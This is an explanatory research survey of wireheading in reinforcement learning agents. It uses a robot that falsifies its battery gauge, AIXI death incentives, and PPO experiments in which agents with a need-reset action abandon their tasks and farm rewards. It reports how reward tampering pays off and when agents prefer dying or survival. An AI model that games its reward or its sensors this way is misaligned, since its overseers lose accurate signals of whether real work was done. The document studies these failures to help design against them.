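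Input tampering has a drawback for the robot, because it also uses the gauge to decide when to recharge. Everitt and colleagues point out that this weakens the incentive to tamper when the agent and its reward formula share the same observations. If the robot had a second gauge that fed only its route planner, it could falsify the first without losing any information it needs.

### Reading, belief and true charge

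The robot's designer could compute drive from the reading, the true charge, or the robot's belief about the true charge. The true charge would be ideal, but *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) points out that an agent can compute only from what it observes, not from the actual state of its environment. Hibbard proposed using the agent's belief. The agent learns a model of the world from its observations and actions, then computes utility from the state of that model.

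For the robot, this means replacing drive with expected drive. Write c for a possible true charge and "history" for everything the robot has observed and done:

expected drive = Σ P(c | history) × D(c)

The reward is the fall in this number. Because the history includes the robot's own act of altering the gauge, a robot that has just made its gauge read 80 still believes that the charge is 20. The table gives the reward in each case.

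| Drive computed from | Robot recharges | Robot alters the gauge | Gauge fails by itself and reads 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reading | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| The robot's belief | 36 | 0 | 0 to 36, depending on its model |
| The true charge | 36 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, a robot with a good model would recognize that its charge was very unlikely to have jumped from 20 to 80 without a charger. If it assigns a one in a million chance to a real jump of that size and a one in a thousand chance to a fault, it will be about 99.9 percent sure that the battery is still low. A robot with a poor model would believe the reading and collect the full reward, then lose it again when it discovered the mistake and its expected drive rose.

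Belief-based reward removes the gain from tampering and also gives the robot a reason to keep its gauge accurate. Suppose the robot thinks its charge is equally likely to be 20 or 80, and the effort of a trip to the charger lowers its reward by 10. Its drive is 36 at a charge of 20 and 0 at 80, so its expected drive is 18. If the gauge works, the robot stays put when it reads 80 and makes the trip when it reads 20, gaining 36 − 10 = 26, for an average gain of 13. If the robot has disabled the gauge, its best option is to make the trip regardless, which gains 18 − 10 = 8 on average. Tampering would therefore reduce its average gain by 5.

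Hibbard's own examples work the same way. In one, a true-or-false variable that the agent can observe keeps its value for four time steps and then takes a random one. The agent scores 1 whenever it has correctly predicted the variable, and it can overwrite its own observations. An agent that leaves its observations alone is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. An agent that overwrites them can only guess and averages 0.5. In the other example, the agent has to infer a variable it never sees from two that it does. The usual sequence has a 1 percent chance of breaking at each step, so an agent that stopped watching would gradually lose track.

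Both results depend on uncertainty. Hibbard acknowledges that in a perfectly predictable world an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, so it has no reason to protect its sensors. It would still gain nothing by altering them. He also describes his demonstration as two examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents.

Everitt and Hutter compare the choice between valuing rewards and valuing states to a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that gives people the most pleasant delusions but makes them useless to the real world. An agent that maximises its reward signal would enter the machine, while one that cares about the state of the world would refuse.

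### What belief-based reward assumes

The robot's model must represent the battery's charge separately from the gauge's reading, and the reward formula must refer to the charge. Hibbard expects designers to supply a description, such as the name and appearance of a person whose health matters, which the agent then matches to something in its learned model. The match may fail, or several things may fit. For example, "the number that shows how full the battery is" could easily match the gauge's reading. Everitt and Hutter show that this mistake would defeat the scheme, because if a state's utility depends on what the agent's sensors report in that state, states with altered sensors get the highest utility. This happens even though the agent computes everything from its model of the world.

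Whether the model represents the charge depends on what the robot has experienced. Everitt and colleagues note that a model trained to predict observations predicts better by tracking a hidden variable only if that variable sometimes affects the observations. The robot might observe the effects of a low battery when its motors slow down, or when the gauge recovers from tampering and shows 20 again. If neither happened during training, a model that tracked only the gauge reading would predict just as well.

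The reward formula also has to match the way the agent represents its belief. Suppose the robot represents its belief as two numbers, the probability that the battery is full followed by the probability that it is empty, so that (0.9, 0.1) means the battery is probably full. If further training reversed the order, the same formula would start to reward an empty battery. An agent might also learn to bring about beliefs that the formula scores incorrectly.

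A robot that can rewrite its own model could try to install the belief that its charge is 80. If it judges this plan by its present model, the new belief is false and the plan gains it nothing. Everitt and colleagues consider two designs that judge plans this way. One considers how it would later act on a changed model, so it may have a reason to keep its present model as it is, and might resist useful training. The other plans as if it will always use its present model, so it has no reason to influence later models. Both conclusions assume that the reward formula stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

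Everitt and colleagues also describe a reward that does not require the agent's beliefs. It depends directly on the full record of actions and observations. For example, the robot could be rewarded only if the record showed that it went to the charger and stayed there. Such a reward exists whenever some fixed rule of behaviour reliably accomplishes the task. But a designer who knew that rule could program the robot to follow it and would not need a reward.

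None of this protects an agent that is honestly mistaken. The smoker in the previous section also had a reward based on belief, and their craving depended on a false expectation about nicotine. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that agents with inaccurate models will have much simpler failures than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This is a fair point, but an agent can be right about pistols and hair dryers and still be wrong about its own internal state, which it often measures with a single sensor that it can't check against anything else.

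### Treating reward as evidence

Hibbard's approach requires the designer to specify what the agent should care about, which is easy for battery charge but harder for vague aims such as making people happy. Everitt and Hutter proposed *value reinforcement learning* for the harder cases. The agent starts with several candidate utility functions, each with a probability, and treats the reward signal as evidence about which is correct.

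Treating reward as evidence of what is valuable does not by itself stop wireheading, because the agent can manipulate the evidence. In one example, a chess program is two-thirds sure that losing is worth −1 and one-third sure that it is worth +1, while a neutral position is worth zero either way. The program can lose on purpose and set its reward sensor to 1. It would then take the signal as proof that losing was good, so it expects a utility of 1 from doing this. A robot unsure which charge level suits its battery best could likewise drain the battery and fake a signal of approval.

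Everitt and Hutter therefore allow the agent only actions that preserve consistency, meaning that after the action it must expect each reward with exactly the probability that its beliefs about the utility functions imply. Faking the signal breaks this rule, because the agent is certain to see a reward of 1 although it thinks there is only a one-third chance that losing deserves it. Under the rule, the agent values losing at −1 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = −1/3, so it plays properly. Everitt and Hutter compare permitted actions to opening a fridge to see whether there is milk, and forbidden ones to holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

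In a toy experiment with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions, an ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state in which its sensor reported the maximum reward. The restricted agent inferred each candidate's probability and, under most settings, had only undeluded states to choose from. However, the theory covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also requires the designer to know of some situations free of tampering, so that the agent's two sets of beliefs start out consistent.

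### Learners that do not aim at reward

The arguments so far concern agents that work out which action will bring the most reward or utility. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that agents trained by reinforcement learning need not do this. In training, reward arrives after an action and strengthens whatever produced that action. A robot that has earned reward only at the charger may therefore learn to seek chargers, or a full battery, without valuing reward itself. It might know that altering the gauge would bring reward and still not alter it.

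Turner describes one way an agent could still come to care about reward. Someone eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be. The reward strengthens the thoughts that came before it, including the thought about reward, so the person becomes slightly more likely to act for the sake of reward. Enough repetitions could lead to wireheading.

Others think the objection covers fewer agents than Turner suggests. The online question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, posted in response, cites an argument by the writer Gwern that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. It asks for proofs or experiments that would settle which ones. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner and the agent in *AIXIjs* clearly do, because they choose actions by predicting future reward. The objection is stronger for a learner that only adjusts its tendencies after receiving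 reward.

Even such a learner can end up tampering, because it can discover the act by accident while exploring. Suppose the robot learns over 2,000 training runs. Each run starts at a charge of 20, ten steps from the charger, and ends when the gauge reads 80. On 5 percent of its moves, the robot explores by picking at random from ten actions, one of which alters the gauge. It will then alter the gauge on its first move in about ten of the runs. If the learning rate is 0.5, the first four of these accidents raise the value of this action from 0 to 18, 27, 31.5 and then 33.8. The last value exceeds 32.6, the value of setting off for the charger, so altering the gauge becomes the robot's usual choice. This can happen even if the robot has no concept of reward and doesn't understand what a gauge is.

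An agent with more foresight might avoid the first accident. Hibbard writes that he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he can predict, from his model of the world, that the drug would change his motives and he would stop valuing his health and the people close to him. A robot that cared about its actual charge could refuse to touch the gauge for the same reason. But many people who become addicted know the risks before they start, so foresight is at best a partial defence.

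An agent's resistance to tampering also depends on its current values. In a discussion of *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, one reader argued that an agent that judges plans by its current values will reject tampering, since a cleaning robot that destroys the camera it uses to spot rubbish will clean up less. Another replied that nothing guarantees that those values oppose tampering. An agent whose values came from a language model, for instance, might give a high rating to a plan to type a command that promises to make it feel amazing.

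The robot in the training example starts without such values, and training will not give it any. The run ends with a reading of 80 whether the robot recharges or alters the gauge, and its training data does not record that the battery was still at 20 in some of those runs.

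## How much an agent can gain by faking its own satisfaction

The cleaning robot got a reward of 36 in one step by altering its gauge, and it gets no more while the gauge stays at 80. But the reading may start to drop again as the battery drains, or the robot may lower it on purpose to raise it again. Adding up the rewards over the robot's whole life shows how much it can gain in these ways.

### The cap on total reward

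Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive after one step, and so on. The reward for each step is the drive before it minus the drive after it, so the first three rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₃) = D₀ − D₃

Each drive in the middle appears once with a minus and once with a plus, so it cancels. Mathematicians call such a sum *telescoping*. After t steps,

total reward = D₀ − Dₜ

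Drive is never negative, so the total reward cannot exceed the starting drive. A robot that starts with a drive of 36 can therefore collect at most 36, however often it resets the gauge. The same limit applies whether drive falls through recharging, faked readings or a mixture of the two.

The agents in Metoyer's experiments have three needs that each start at 0.5. Drive is the sum of the squared needs, so an agent can gain at most 0.75. The action that sets every need to zero does not raise this cap, because zero is an ordinary value of drive and the same terms still cancel.

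In a smaller example, an agent has one need that starts at 0.5, and its drive is the square of that need. Resetting the need to zero gives a reward of 0.25, and further resets give none. Suppose the agent then tries to get more reward by letting the need grow for three steps before resetting it.

| Step | Need before | Need after | Reward | Reward discounted at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.010 |
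| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.03 | −0.027 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.05 | −0.041 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0 | +0.09 | +0.066 |
| Total | | | 0 | −0.012 |

The agent loses reward gradually as the need grows and gets the same amount back when it presses reset. With discounting, it makes a small net loss because the losses come before the gain. Repeating the cycle forever would lose it about 0.035 in total. It does better by resetting at every step, so that the need never grows.

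### What discounting adds

With a discount factor below 1, the drives in the middle no longer cancel completely. D₁ counts as −1 in the first reward and as +γ in the second, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. D₂ leaves γ times as much, and so on. The final drive appears only once, so nothing offsets it:

return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γᵗ⁻²Dₜ₋₁) − γᵗ⁻¹Dₜ

Metoyer proves this identity for episodes of any length. Every term after D₀ is zero or negative, so the starting drive is still the most any behaviour can earn.

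If life never ends and drive stays within bounds, the last term disappears. The weights on the remaining drives, (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ and so on, add up to 1, so the return is the starting drive minus a weighted average of all later drives, with the near future counting most. On its trip to the charger, the robot spends ten steps at a drive of 36 before it recharges. This reduces its return by about 3.4, giving 36 − 3.4 = 32.6, the value from the previous section.

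This is also why seeking reward and keeping the body stable are equivalent in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. The agent cannot change D₀, so it can increase its return only by lowering its average drive from then on. Their proof uses the same algebra for paths that end at the setpoint, where the final drive is zero.

At γ = 1, the factor (1 − γ) is zero and the intermediate drives drop out, as in the hill walk. When γ is just below 1, they have very little effect. At γ = 0.99, a robot with a drive of 36 loses only about 0.33 by delaying its trip to the charger by one step, which is 1 percent of the trip's value of 32.6.

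Yoshida and colleagues mention a link to *reward shaping*, a technique that Andrew Ng and others analysed in 1999. Shaping gives a learner extra reward for progress, in a form that speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Homeostatic reward splits into a shaping payment and a penalty:

D − D′ = (D − γD′) − (1 − γ)D′

Here D is the drive before a step and D′ is the drive after it. The first bracket is the shaping reward, so only the small penalty at the end affects which behaviour is best.

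### Rises in drive that the reward leaves out

The cancellation works only if the drive at the end of one reward is also the drive at the start of the next. If drive rises in between and the reward ignores the rise, the agent can later earn reward for removing a need that cost it nothing. Write U for the sum of all such rises. Without discounting,

total reward = D₀ − Dₜ + U

Nothing limits U. The two calculations below follow from the reward formula, but neither comes from the published papers.

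In the first case, the designer rewards the agent only for the effects of its own actions, while its needs grow in the background. The first three steps in the table then give 0 instead of −0.01, −0.03 and −0.05, and the reset still gives 0.09. Each cycle now yields 0.09, so a hundred cycles yield 9, although the agent's total should be capped at 0.25. Discounting keeps the value finite but does not restore the cap. At γ = 0.99, an endless series of cycles is worth about 2.2 at the start.

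This design also rewards the agent for letting its need grow. If the agent waits nine steps instead of three, the need reaches 0.9 and the reset gives a reward of 0.81, or 0.081 per step instead of 0.0225. An agent that can fake its relief, or is sure of finding food, does best by getting as hungry as it can first.

In the second calculation, a variable starts at its setpoint, and the setpoint then rises by 0.3, so drive goes from 0 to 0.09. If the reward includes this rise in drive, the agent gets −0.09 when the setpoint moves and +0.09 when the variable catches up, so the cap still holds. But if the designer compares drive only just before and just after each outcome, using the new setpoint both times, the agent gets the +0.09 without the loss. Each further 0.3 rise in the setpoint lets the agent gain another 0.09 by raising the variable by 0.3. Escalation of cocaine use follows this pattern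 if each dose raises the setpoint.

Metoyer avoids the first problem by including the growth of needs in the same update as their relief, so the reward counts both. However, each need resets to 0.5 after an episode's last reward, so the agent receives no penalty for any rise this causes. The cap of 0.75 therefore applies to each episode, and an agent could collect up to 750 over a thousand episodes. This should not distort what the agent learns, because Metoyer trained it to maximise the return within an episode.

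Keramati and Gutkin's proof also counts growth in drive, since it assigns a reward or penalty to every change in the internal state. Their ethanol simulation does the same by adding up changes in drive over 24 hours. However, they introduce K as the effect of an outcome such as food. A programmer who took that literally and applied the formula only when the agent ate would accidentally remove the cap on what the agent can gain by faking satisfaction.

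Two of the model's own extensions also remove the limit on how much reward an agent can gain. One bases reward on estimated relief, as with the calorie-free drink. The other adds a term T for tasty food, so an animal that eats one unit and then burns it off returns to its starting state with a net gain of T.

Keramati and Gutkin show that, if drive is the square of the gap, the bonus T changes the reward for each bite exactly as raising the setpoint by T/2K would. The animal behaves as if it read its internal state as that much lower than it is. With T = 5 and K = 1, an animal at its setpoint eats as if it were 2.5 units short of food. A real setpoint shift of that size would leave the cap in place if losses were counted along with gains. T removes the cap because the animal gets the bonus when it eats and does not lose it when the food is used up.

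The cocaine model is harder to classify. Keramati and colleagues describe the reward for a dose and the slow rise in the setpoint as separate effects, so the animal appears to be rewarded for closing the gap but not penalized when the rising setpoint widens it. Adding that penalty would probably not deter a new user anyway. If the first dose moves the variable from 0 to 20 and the setpoint from 100 to 100.1, the dose gives a reward of 3,600 and the shift reduces it by about 16. The harm comes later, as the need returns larger each day, and an animal that looks only a few doses ahead will not take it into account.

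### Real and faked relief earn the same

Even where the cap holds, an agent with no other objective does best by faking satisfaction. The return is the starting drive minus the average of later drives, so it is highest when drive falls to zero at the first step and stays there. A robot can achieve this by altering its gauge and holding it at 80, but an honest robot cannot, because it needs ten steps to reach the charger and has to go back whenever the battery runs down.

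Keramati and Gutkin's equivalence result guarantees that an agent that maximises reward will also stabilise the quantity in the reward formula. In their model that quantity is the internal state itself, because the agent observes its state perfectly. In the robot it is the gauge reading, so the result guarantees only that a perfect learner will stabilise the reading, and it does not rule out faking satisfaction.

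The cap does limit how much the agent gains by cheating. On this one trip the robot gains 3.4 by altering the gauge instead of recharging. At γ = 0.999 it would gain less than 0.4. If altering the gauge took effort or risked damage that outweighed this gain, the robot would do better to recharge. By contrast, no realistic amount of effort or damage could outweigh the enormous reward that the *AIXIjs* tile gives at every step.

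The limit is useful when the agent can also earn reward in another way. Metoyer's agents receive a reward for completing a task, which is close to 1 if they finish quickly. Any episode in which the agent fails the task earns at most 0.75, however it mixes farming and tampering. If some way of completing the task earns a total return above 0.75, the best plan must complete it, though that plan may still use the reset action once or twice. This argument applies only to the best plan, which Metoyer's trained agents mostly failed to find.

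### If the neglected variable kills the agent

The robot with the altered gauge still has a battery at 20 percent and will eventually stop. Whether stopping lowers its total reward depends on how the calculation treats the end of its operation. The table shows the undiscounted total reward for a robot that starts with a drive of 36. With a flat battery and an accurate gauge, its drive would be 64.

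| What happens | Final drive in the formula | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| It recharges, and someone later switches it off | 0 | 36 |
| It never recharges, with an accurate gauge, and the battery runs flat | 64 | −28 |
| It alters the gauge to 80 and the battery runs flat | 0 | 36 |

An agent with an accurate gauge is punished for neglecting its needs well before the neglect kills it. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned to stay away from extreme states without having to reach a lethal one, because each step away from the setpoint brought immediate punishment. The altered gauge removes these punishments, and the robot gets as much reward by dying as by recharging.

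In the identity for discounted return, the final drive has no factor of (1 − γ), so it counts far more than a single earlier drive. Dying at a given level of drive, whether hungry or satisfied, therefore gives the agent the same return as staying at that level forever.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied death in agents based on AIXI, the theoretical design that Ring and Orseau also used. The probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, since a dead agent observes nothing. They proved that the agent then behaves exactly as if death were a state that it could never leave and that always gave zero reward. The zero follows from the rewards stopping, so no designer has to put it in. *Value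 Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a later paper on giving such agents other goals, credits them with making this link rigorous.

If death has a reward of zero, an agent that earns 0.6 per step at γ = 0.9 avoids it, because the agent expects a return of 6 from living on. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward the agent receives while alive, the expected return falls to −4 and the agent prefers to die. Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change which behaviour is best, but here the reward for death stays at zero. Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative and seeks it if they are always negative. They suggest that designers could use this to build agents that destroy themselves once they become capable enough to do so, though they note that a suicidal agent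 would itself be dangerous.

Homeostatic rewards can be positive or negative, so neither theorem applies directly, but one can still compare the value of living with zero. Take the agent with one need from the earlier table, with an honest sensor and γ = 0.9. At its setpoint, with the four-step cycle ahead of it, it expects a return of about −0.035. Relieving the need at every second step would still give about −0.005. If it could switch itself off, it would do better to switch off. With a need of 0.5 and relief one step away, the same agent expects about +0.22 and wants to live. In general, the agent gains by dying whenever it expects its average future drive to be higher than its present drive. This is the opposite of what a designer would want from a self-maintaining machine, since the robot would value its survival least just after a full recharge. (The proof that reward-seeking keeps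 the body stable does not cover this case, because it does not allow the agent to cut its life short.)

A robot with its gauge fixed at 80 is indifferent between surviving and dying, since both give it zero reward. Martin and colleagues exclude situations in which every action is worth zero, because the agent then has no interesting decision to make. Successful tampering puts a homeostatic agent with no other objective in that situation, so it becomes indifferent to recharging.

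A designer can change this by setting the reward for death explicitly. Suppose the robot receives a reward of −100 when its battery goes flat. It now has a reason to recharge even when its gauge reads 80. But its best plan is to alter the gauge first, collect the 36 immediately and then drive to the charger, which earns more than the 32.6 it would get without tampering. The penalty gives the robot a reason to survive but doesn't stop it from altering the gauge. Similarly, Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner used the delusion box and still worked to survive. Discounting also weakens the penalty. If the battery has 500 steps left, a reward of −100 is worth only about −0.7 now, so if the trip takes effort, the robot will put it off. It must then judge how long it can wait without an accurate gauge.

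The robot may also misjudge the danger, because an agent with only one life cannot learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues proved that an AIXI-like agent in a risky environment grows steadily more confident that the environment is safe, because it treats each risk it survives as evidence of safety. Suppose a robot initially considers it equally likely that running on an altered gauge is harmless and that it carries a 10 percent chance of death each day. If the robot survives 20 days, it will be about 89 percent sure that the practice is harmless, and after 50 days it will be more than 99 percent sure. An agent that never takes the risk does not become overconfident in this way. In one of Martin and colleagues' examples, an agent that never jumps off a cliff continues to believe that jumping might kill it.

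A learner trained over many episodes has an advantage here, because training continues after each death and it can learn from the result. But it can learn only from deaths that occur in training. In the robot example, each of the 2,000 training runs ended as soon as the gauge read 80, before the battery could run flat.

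## Experiments with artificial agents that can reset their own needs

Metoyer tested how ordinary learning algorithms behave when they can fake their own satisfaction, which calculations about ideal agents do not show. Metoyer trained agents with artificial needs on small puzzles and let some of them reset their needs at will. Nearly all the agents that could reset their needs failed to solve the puzzles, even though on every layout Metoyer checked, solving the puzzle would have earned more reward than only faking satisfaction.

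### Three needs in a small world

The puzzles come from MiniGrid, a collection of simple worlds made of square tiles. In DoorKey, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agent sees only a patch of seven by seven tiles and has seven actions to choose from. If it succeeds after t steps, it earns a task reward of

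1 − 0.9 × t / (step limit)

A DoorKey agent earns a task reward of about 0.98 if it finishes in 17 steps, the median length of the shortest solution, and no task reward if it fails.

Metoyer added needs to explore, to grasp and to open. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5, grows by a fixed amount per step and has a setpoint of zero. Seeing a view for the first time in an episode lowers the need to explore by 0.1. Picking up an object clears the need to grasp, and opening or closing a door clears the need to open. The agent also earns a homeostatic reward equal to the fall in the sum of the squared needs. For example, picking up the key at the start takes the need to grasp from 0.5 to 0, which earns about 0.25. The agent therefore earns reward for steps that lead towards a solution.

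The learner was *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a widely used algorithm. A neural network gives each action a probability and estimates the value of the current situation. After each batch of experience, PPO makes actions that turned out better than the estimate more likely and the others less likely. The difference between how an action turned out and the estimate is the action's *advantage*. PPO also gives the network a small bonus for random choices so that it keeps exploring. In most runs Metoyer used *advantage normalization*, which rescales the advantages in each small batch to a standard size.

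MiniGrid's seventh action normally does nothing in these puzzles. In the tampering runs, it set all three needs to zero, so an agent that pressed it at the start immediately earned the full 0.75 that the cap allows.

### Success with and without the reset action

Metoyer trained 20 agents in each setting for two million steps, each from a different random starting point. An agent counted as solving the puzzle if it succeeded in at least 90 percent of episodes during the last tenth of training.

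| Puzzle | Growth of needs per step | Normalization | Solved without reset | Solved with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey, 71 of 80 agents solved the puzzle without the reset action, and 2 of 80 solved it with the action available. The nine agents that failed without it, all in the third row, farmed the key. The reset action had a larger effect than Metoyer had predicted, which was that about 6 of the 20 KeyCorridor agents would succeed despite it.

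The agents with the reset action also did worse than agents that had no needs. In DoorKey with normalization, 11 of 20 agents solved the puzzle when they learned from the task reward alone. Homeostatic reward raised this to 20 of 20 when the agents could not reset their needs, and lowered it to 1 of 20 when they could. In KeyCorridor, all 20 agents solved the puzzle with the task reward alone.

Homeostatic reward helped agents in DoorKey, but regulation had little to do with it. When Metoyer stopped the needs from growing back, so that each could yield only a limited reward per episode, agents learned just as quickly. The median agent first solved the puzzle after about 283,000 steps, compared with 312,000 when needs grew back at 1/160 per step. The agents seem to have benefited from the rewards for the key and the door.

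### Why this is a failure of learning

An ideal agent would use the reset action and still solve the puzzle. Metoyer calculated the best policy exactly for a simplified DoorKey grid. When needs grow by 1/160 per step, that policy presses reset once, which adds only 0.012 to its return, and then goes to the goal. When needs grow by 1/40 per step, it presses reset twice, which adds only 0.048.

Metoyer then checked 200 layouts of each full puzzle by finding the shortest solution and adding either one reset at the start or one at the start and another just before the goal. The better of these two plans returned at least 1.46 on every DoorKey layout, about twice the 0.75 that an agent can earn without solving the puzzle. Metoyer did these checks after the experiments and for an agent that sees the whole grid, whereas the trained agents saw only part of it.

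When Metoyer replayed the trained DoorKey agents on the same layouts, their median total return was about 0.69 to 0.72, depending on the setting. They collected 93 to 96 percent of the maximum homeostatic reward but almost no task reward. During training, they picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 percent, and their episodes usually ran close to the 640-step limit.

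Metoyer does not claim that PPO learned to tamper, because the agents' behaviour was close to random. A policy's *entropy* measures how random its choices are. It is zero if the agent always makes the same choice, and 1.946 if all seven actions are equally likely. Across the four DoorKey settings, median entropy ranged from 1.84 to 1.94 for agents with the reset action and from 0.07 to 1.14 for agents without it.

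The agents did adjust how often they pressed reset, however. With normalization, they pressed on about 6 percent of steps when needs grew at 1/160 per step and on 27 percent when needs grew at 1/40. An agent choosing at random would press on 14 percent. A rough calculation suggests why both rates were enough to keep the drive low. At 6 percent, an agent presses about every 16 steps, and each need grows by 0.1 in that time, so the drive reaches only about 3 × 0.1² = 0.03, compared with 0.75 at the start. At 27 percent, an agent presses about every four steps, which also keeps each need near 0.1.

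The cap made abandoning the puzzle a poor choice, but PPO does not compare all possible policies and pick the best. This fits Turner's argument that many learners do not aim at reward, though reward did not strengthen a tendency to solve the puzzle in these agents either.

### An untested explanation

Metoyer suggests that a nearly random agent already does so well under homeostatic reward that it has little left to learn from it. A random agent presses reset about 91 times in a 640-step episode, which keeps its needs low without any skill and leaves mostly the timing of presses to learn. Each press also brings immediate relief, whereas a random agent rarely reaches the goal. If normalization rescales both together, the frequent relief may obscure the rare success.

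Some of the training records fit this account. Of the 80 DoorKey agents with the reset action, 79 reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 of the two million steps. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only seven had partly learned to solve the puzzle before their success rate fell. Most had found the goal by chance and never learned from it. The seven that had partly learned pressed reset more often before their success declined.

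However, Metoyer did not measure how much a completely random agent would earn. The data also cannot show whether the account is right about normalization. Agents with the reset action also failed without normalization, but so did all 20 agents trained on the task reward alone. The size of the bonus for random choices could be another cause of the failures. Metoyer used the same value in every run, and the failing agents ended up close to maximum randomness, so varying it would be an obvious next experiment.

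### Putting a price on each reset

Metoyer then subtracted a fixed amount from the agent's reward each time it used the reset action. These runs used DoorKey with normalization and needs that grew by 1/160 per step.

| Cost per press | Agents that solved the puzzle | Median share of steps spent pressing | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 |
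| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 |

In the simplified grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty exceeds about 0.011, so the penalty that restored learning was larger than the one needed to deter an ideal agent. Metoyer tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, and the threshold may differ in the full puzzle because the simplified grid leaves out the need to explore.

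The change between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1 per press is also what one would expect if a comfortable random policy was the obstacle. At γ = 0.99, an agent that presses on one step in seven incurs a discounted total penalty of about 0.14 at the lower setting and 1.43 at the higher one. The first total is well below the maximum homeostatic reward of 0.75, but the second exceeds it and would leave the agent with a net loss. This calculation does not prove the explanation, but it suggests that the penalty must be large enough to make careless pressing a net loss, as well as deliberate pressing.

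Even with a penalty of 0.1 per press, seven of the 20 agents pressed at least once per episode on average. Agents also learned more slowly than they did without the reset action. Their success rate averaged 60 percent over training, compared with 90 percent when the action was unavailable and 82 percent when the penalty was 1.

### Farming the key

Some agents without the reset action farmed the key, repeatedly dropping it and picking it up. In DoorKey with normalization, no agent kept doing this when needs grew at 1/160 per step. Four of 20 did at 1/60, 9 of 20 at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30.

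Farming was a bad strategy. At a growth rate of 1/20, farming agents kept the need to grasp low, but their other two needs stayed near the maximum of 1. Their total homeostatic reward per episode was between −1.5 and −1.3, so their drive rose from 0.75 at the start of an episode to between 2.0 and 2.3 at the end.

A little farming can raise the return when needs grow quickly. When needs grew at a rate of 1/20, the shortest solution earned no more than 0.75 on 35 of the 200 DoorKey layouts, because the needs rose while the agent walked to the goal. Dropping and picking up the key once raised the return to at least 0.97 on every layout. Nearly all of the best plans Metoyer found at that rate included this detour, and they still solved the puzzle.

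Normalization also mattered, for reasons that Metoyer did not predict. Without it, no agent with homeostatic reward farmed the key. Metoyer also removed the cap by replacing homeostatic reward with a fixed bonus for every relieving event, again without normalization. All 20 agents then farmed the key, picking it up about 297 times per episode and collecting a bonus of 77, about a hundred times the homeostatic maximum. In KeyCorridor, agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training. By the end, none of the 80 agents without the reset action counted as farming, and all of them solved the puzzle.

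### Nine failed predictions

Metoyer wrote down predictions before every round of experiments except the first, and from the third round on recorded a digital fingerprint of the predictions file. Readers can use the fingerprint to check that the file has not changed since it was recorded, but they have only Metoyer's word for when that was. The predictions covered 23 hypotheses, and the results did not support nine of them.

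| What Metoyer expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| One formula, combining need growth, discounting and the size of the reward, predicts farming | After a change in discounting, the formula predicted at most 2 farmers in 10, and there were 7 |
| Agents do not farm if each event pays only once per episode | The rule for spotting farmers labelled all 10 agents as farmers, although they were only prolonging episodes |
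| Agents start farming before they first find the goal | Starting agents near the goal early in training left 10 of 20 farming, compared with 9 without this help |
| Larger homeostatic rewards increase farming, and normalization removes the effect of size | Without normalization, no agent farmed at any size |
| Needs that grow back speed up learning | Agents learned no faster than when needs did not grow back |
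| Normalization makes more agents press reset repeatedly | Every agent did so, with or without it |
| At a price of 0.1, agents keep pressing and fail | All 20 solved the puzzle |
| Agents also farm in KeyCorridor | None did by the end of training |
| At least a fifth of the agents that reached the goal and later failed had partly learned the puzzle | Only 7 of 77 had |

The failed predictions are mostly about mechanisms. Metoyer correctly predicted that the reset action would stop agents from solving the puzzle, and the differences in success rates are far too large to be due to chance. The explanation for this effect is much less secure, particularly since Metoyer revised it after some of these predictions failed.

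### Needs without a body

The experiments used two small puzzles, one learning algorithm and essentially one configuration of it. The reset action was available at every moment, which the designer of a real machine could avoid. Because of a programming fault, the agents could not earn reward for opening doors during the first episode of each of the 16 parallel copies of the puzzle. The cap holds despite the fault, but Metoyer cannot say how much the fault affected learning.

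The needs are counters that do not track any physical state. An agent that keeps its need to grasp at zero loses only the task reward and does not weaken or run out of power. The reset action tampers with the input to the reward formula, but it does not misrepresent a separate true variable, as a robot does when it alters its battery gauge. The results therefore show that a learner can neglect a task once it controls its own satisfaction, but not whether it would neglect its body.

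### The noisy television

Experiments on curiosity had already raised a similar problem. A curious agent earns reward when it fails to predict what happens next, which leads it to explore places it does not yet understand. Normally the reward fades as the agent learns to predict its surroundings, but the agent can never learn to predict a television that shows random images. If the reward is the surprise of each new image, −ln p, a television with eight equally likely channels would yield about 2.1 per change of channel, and this reward would not fade.

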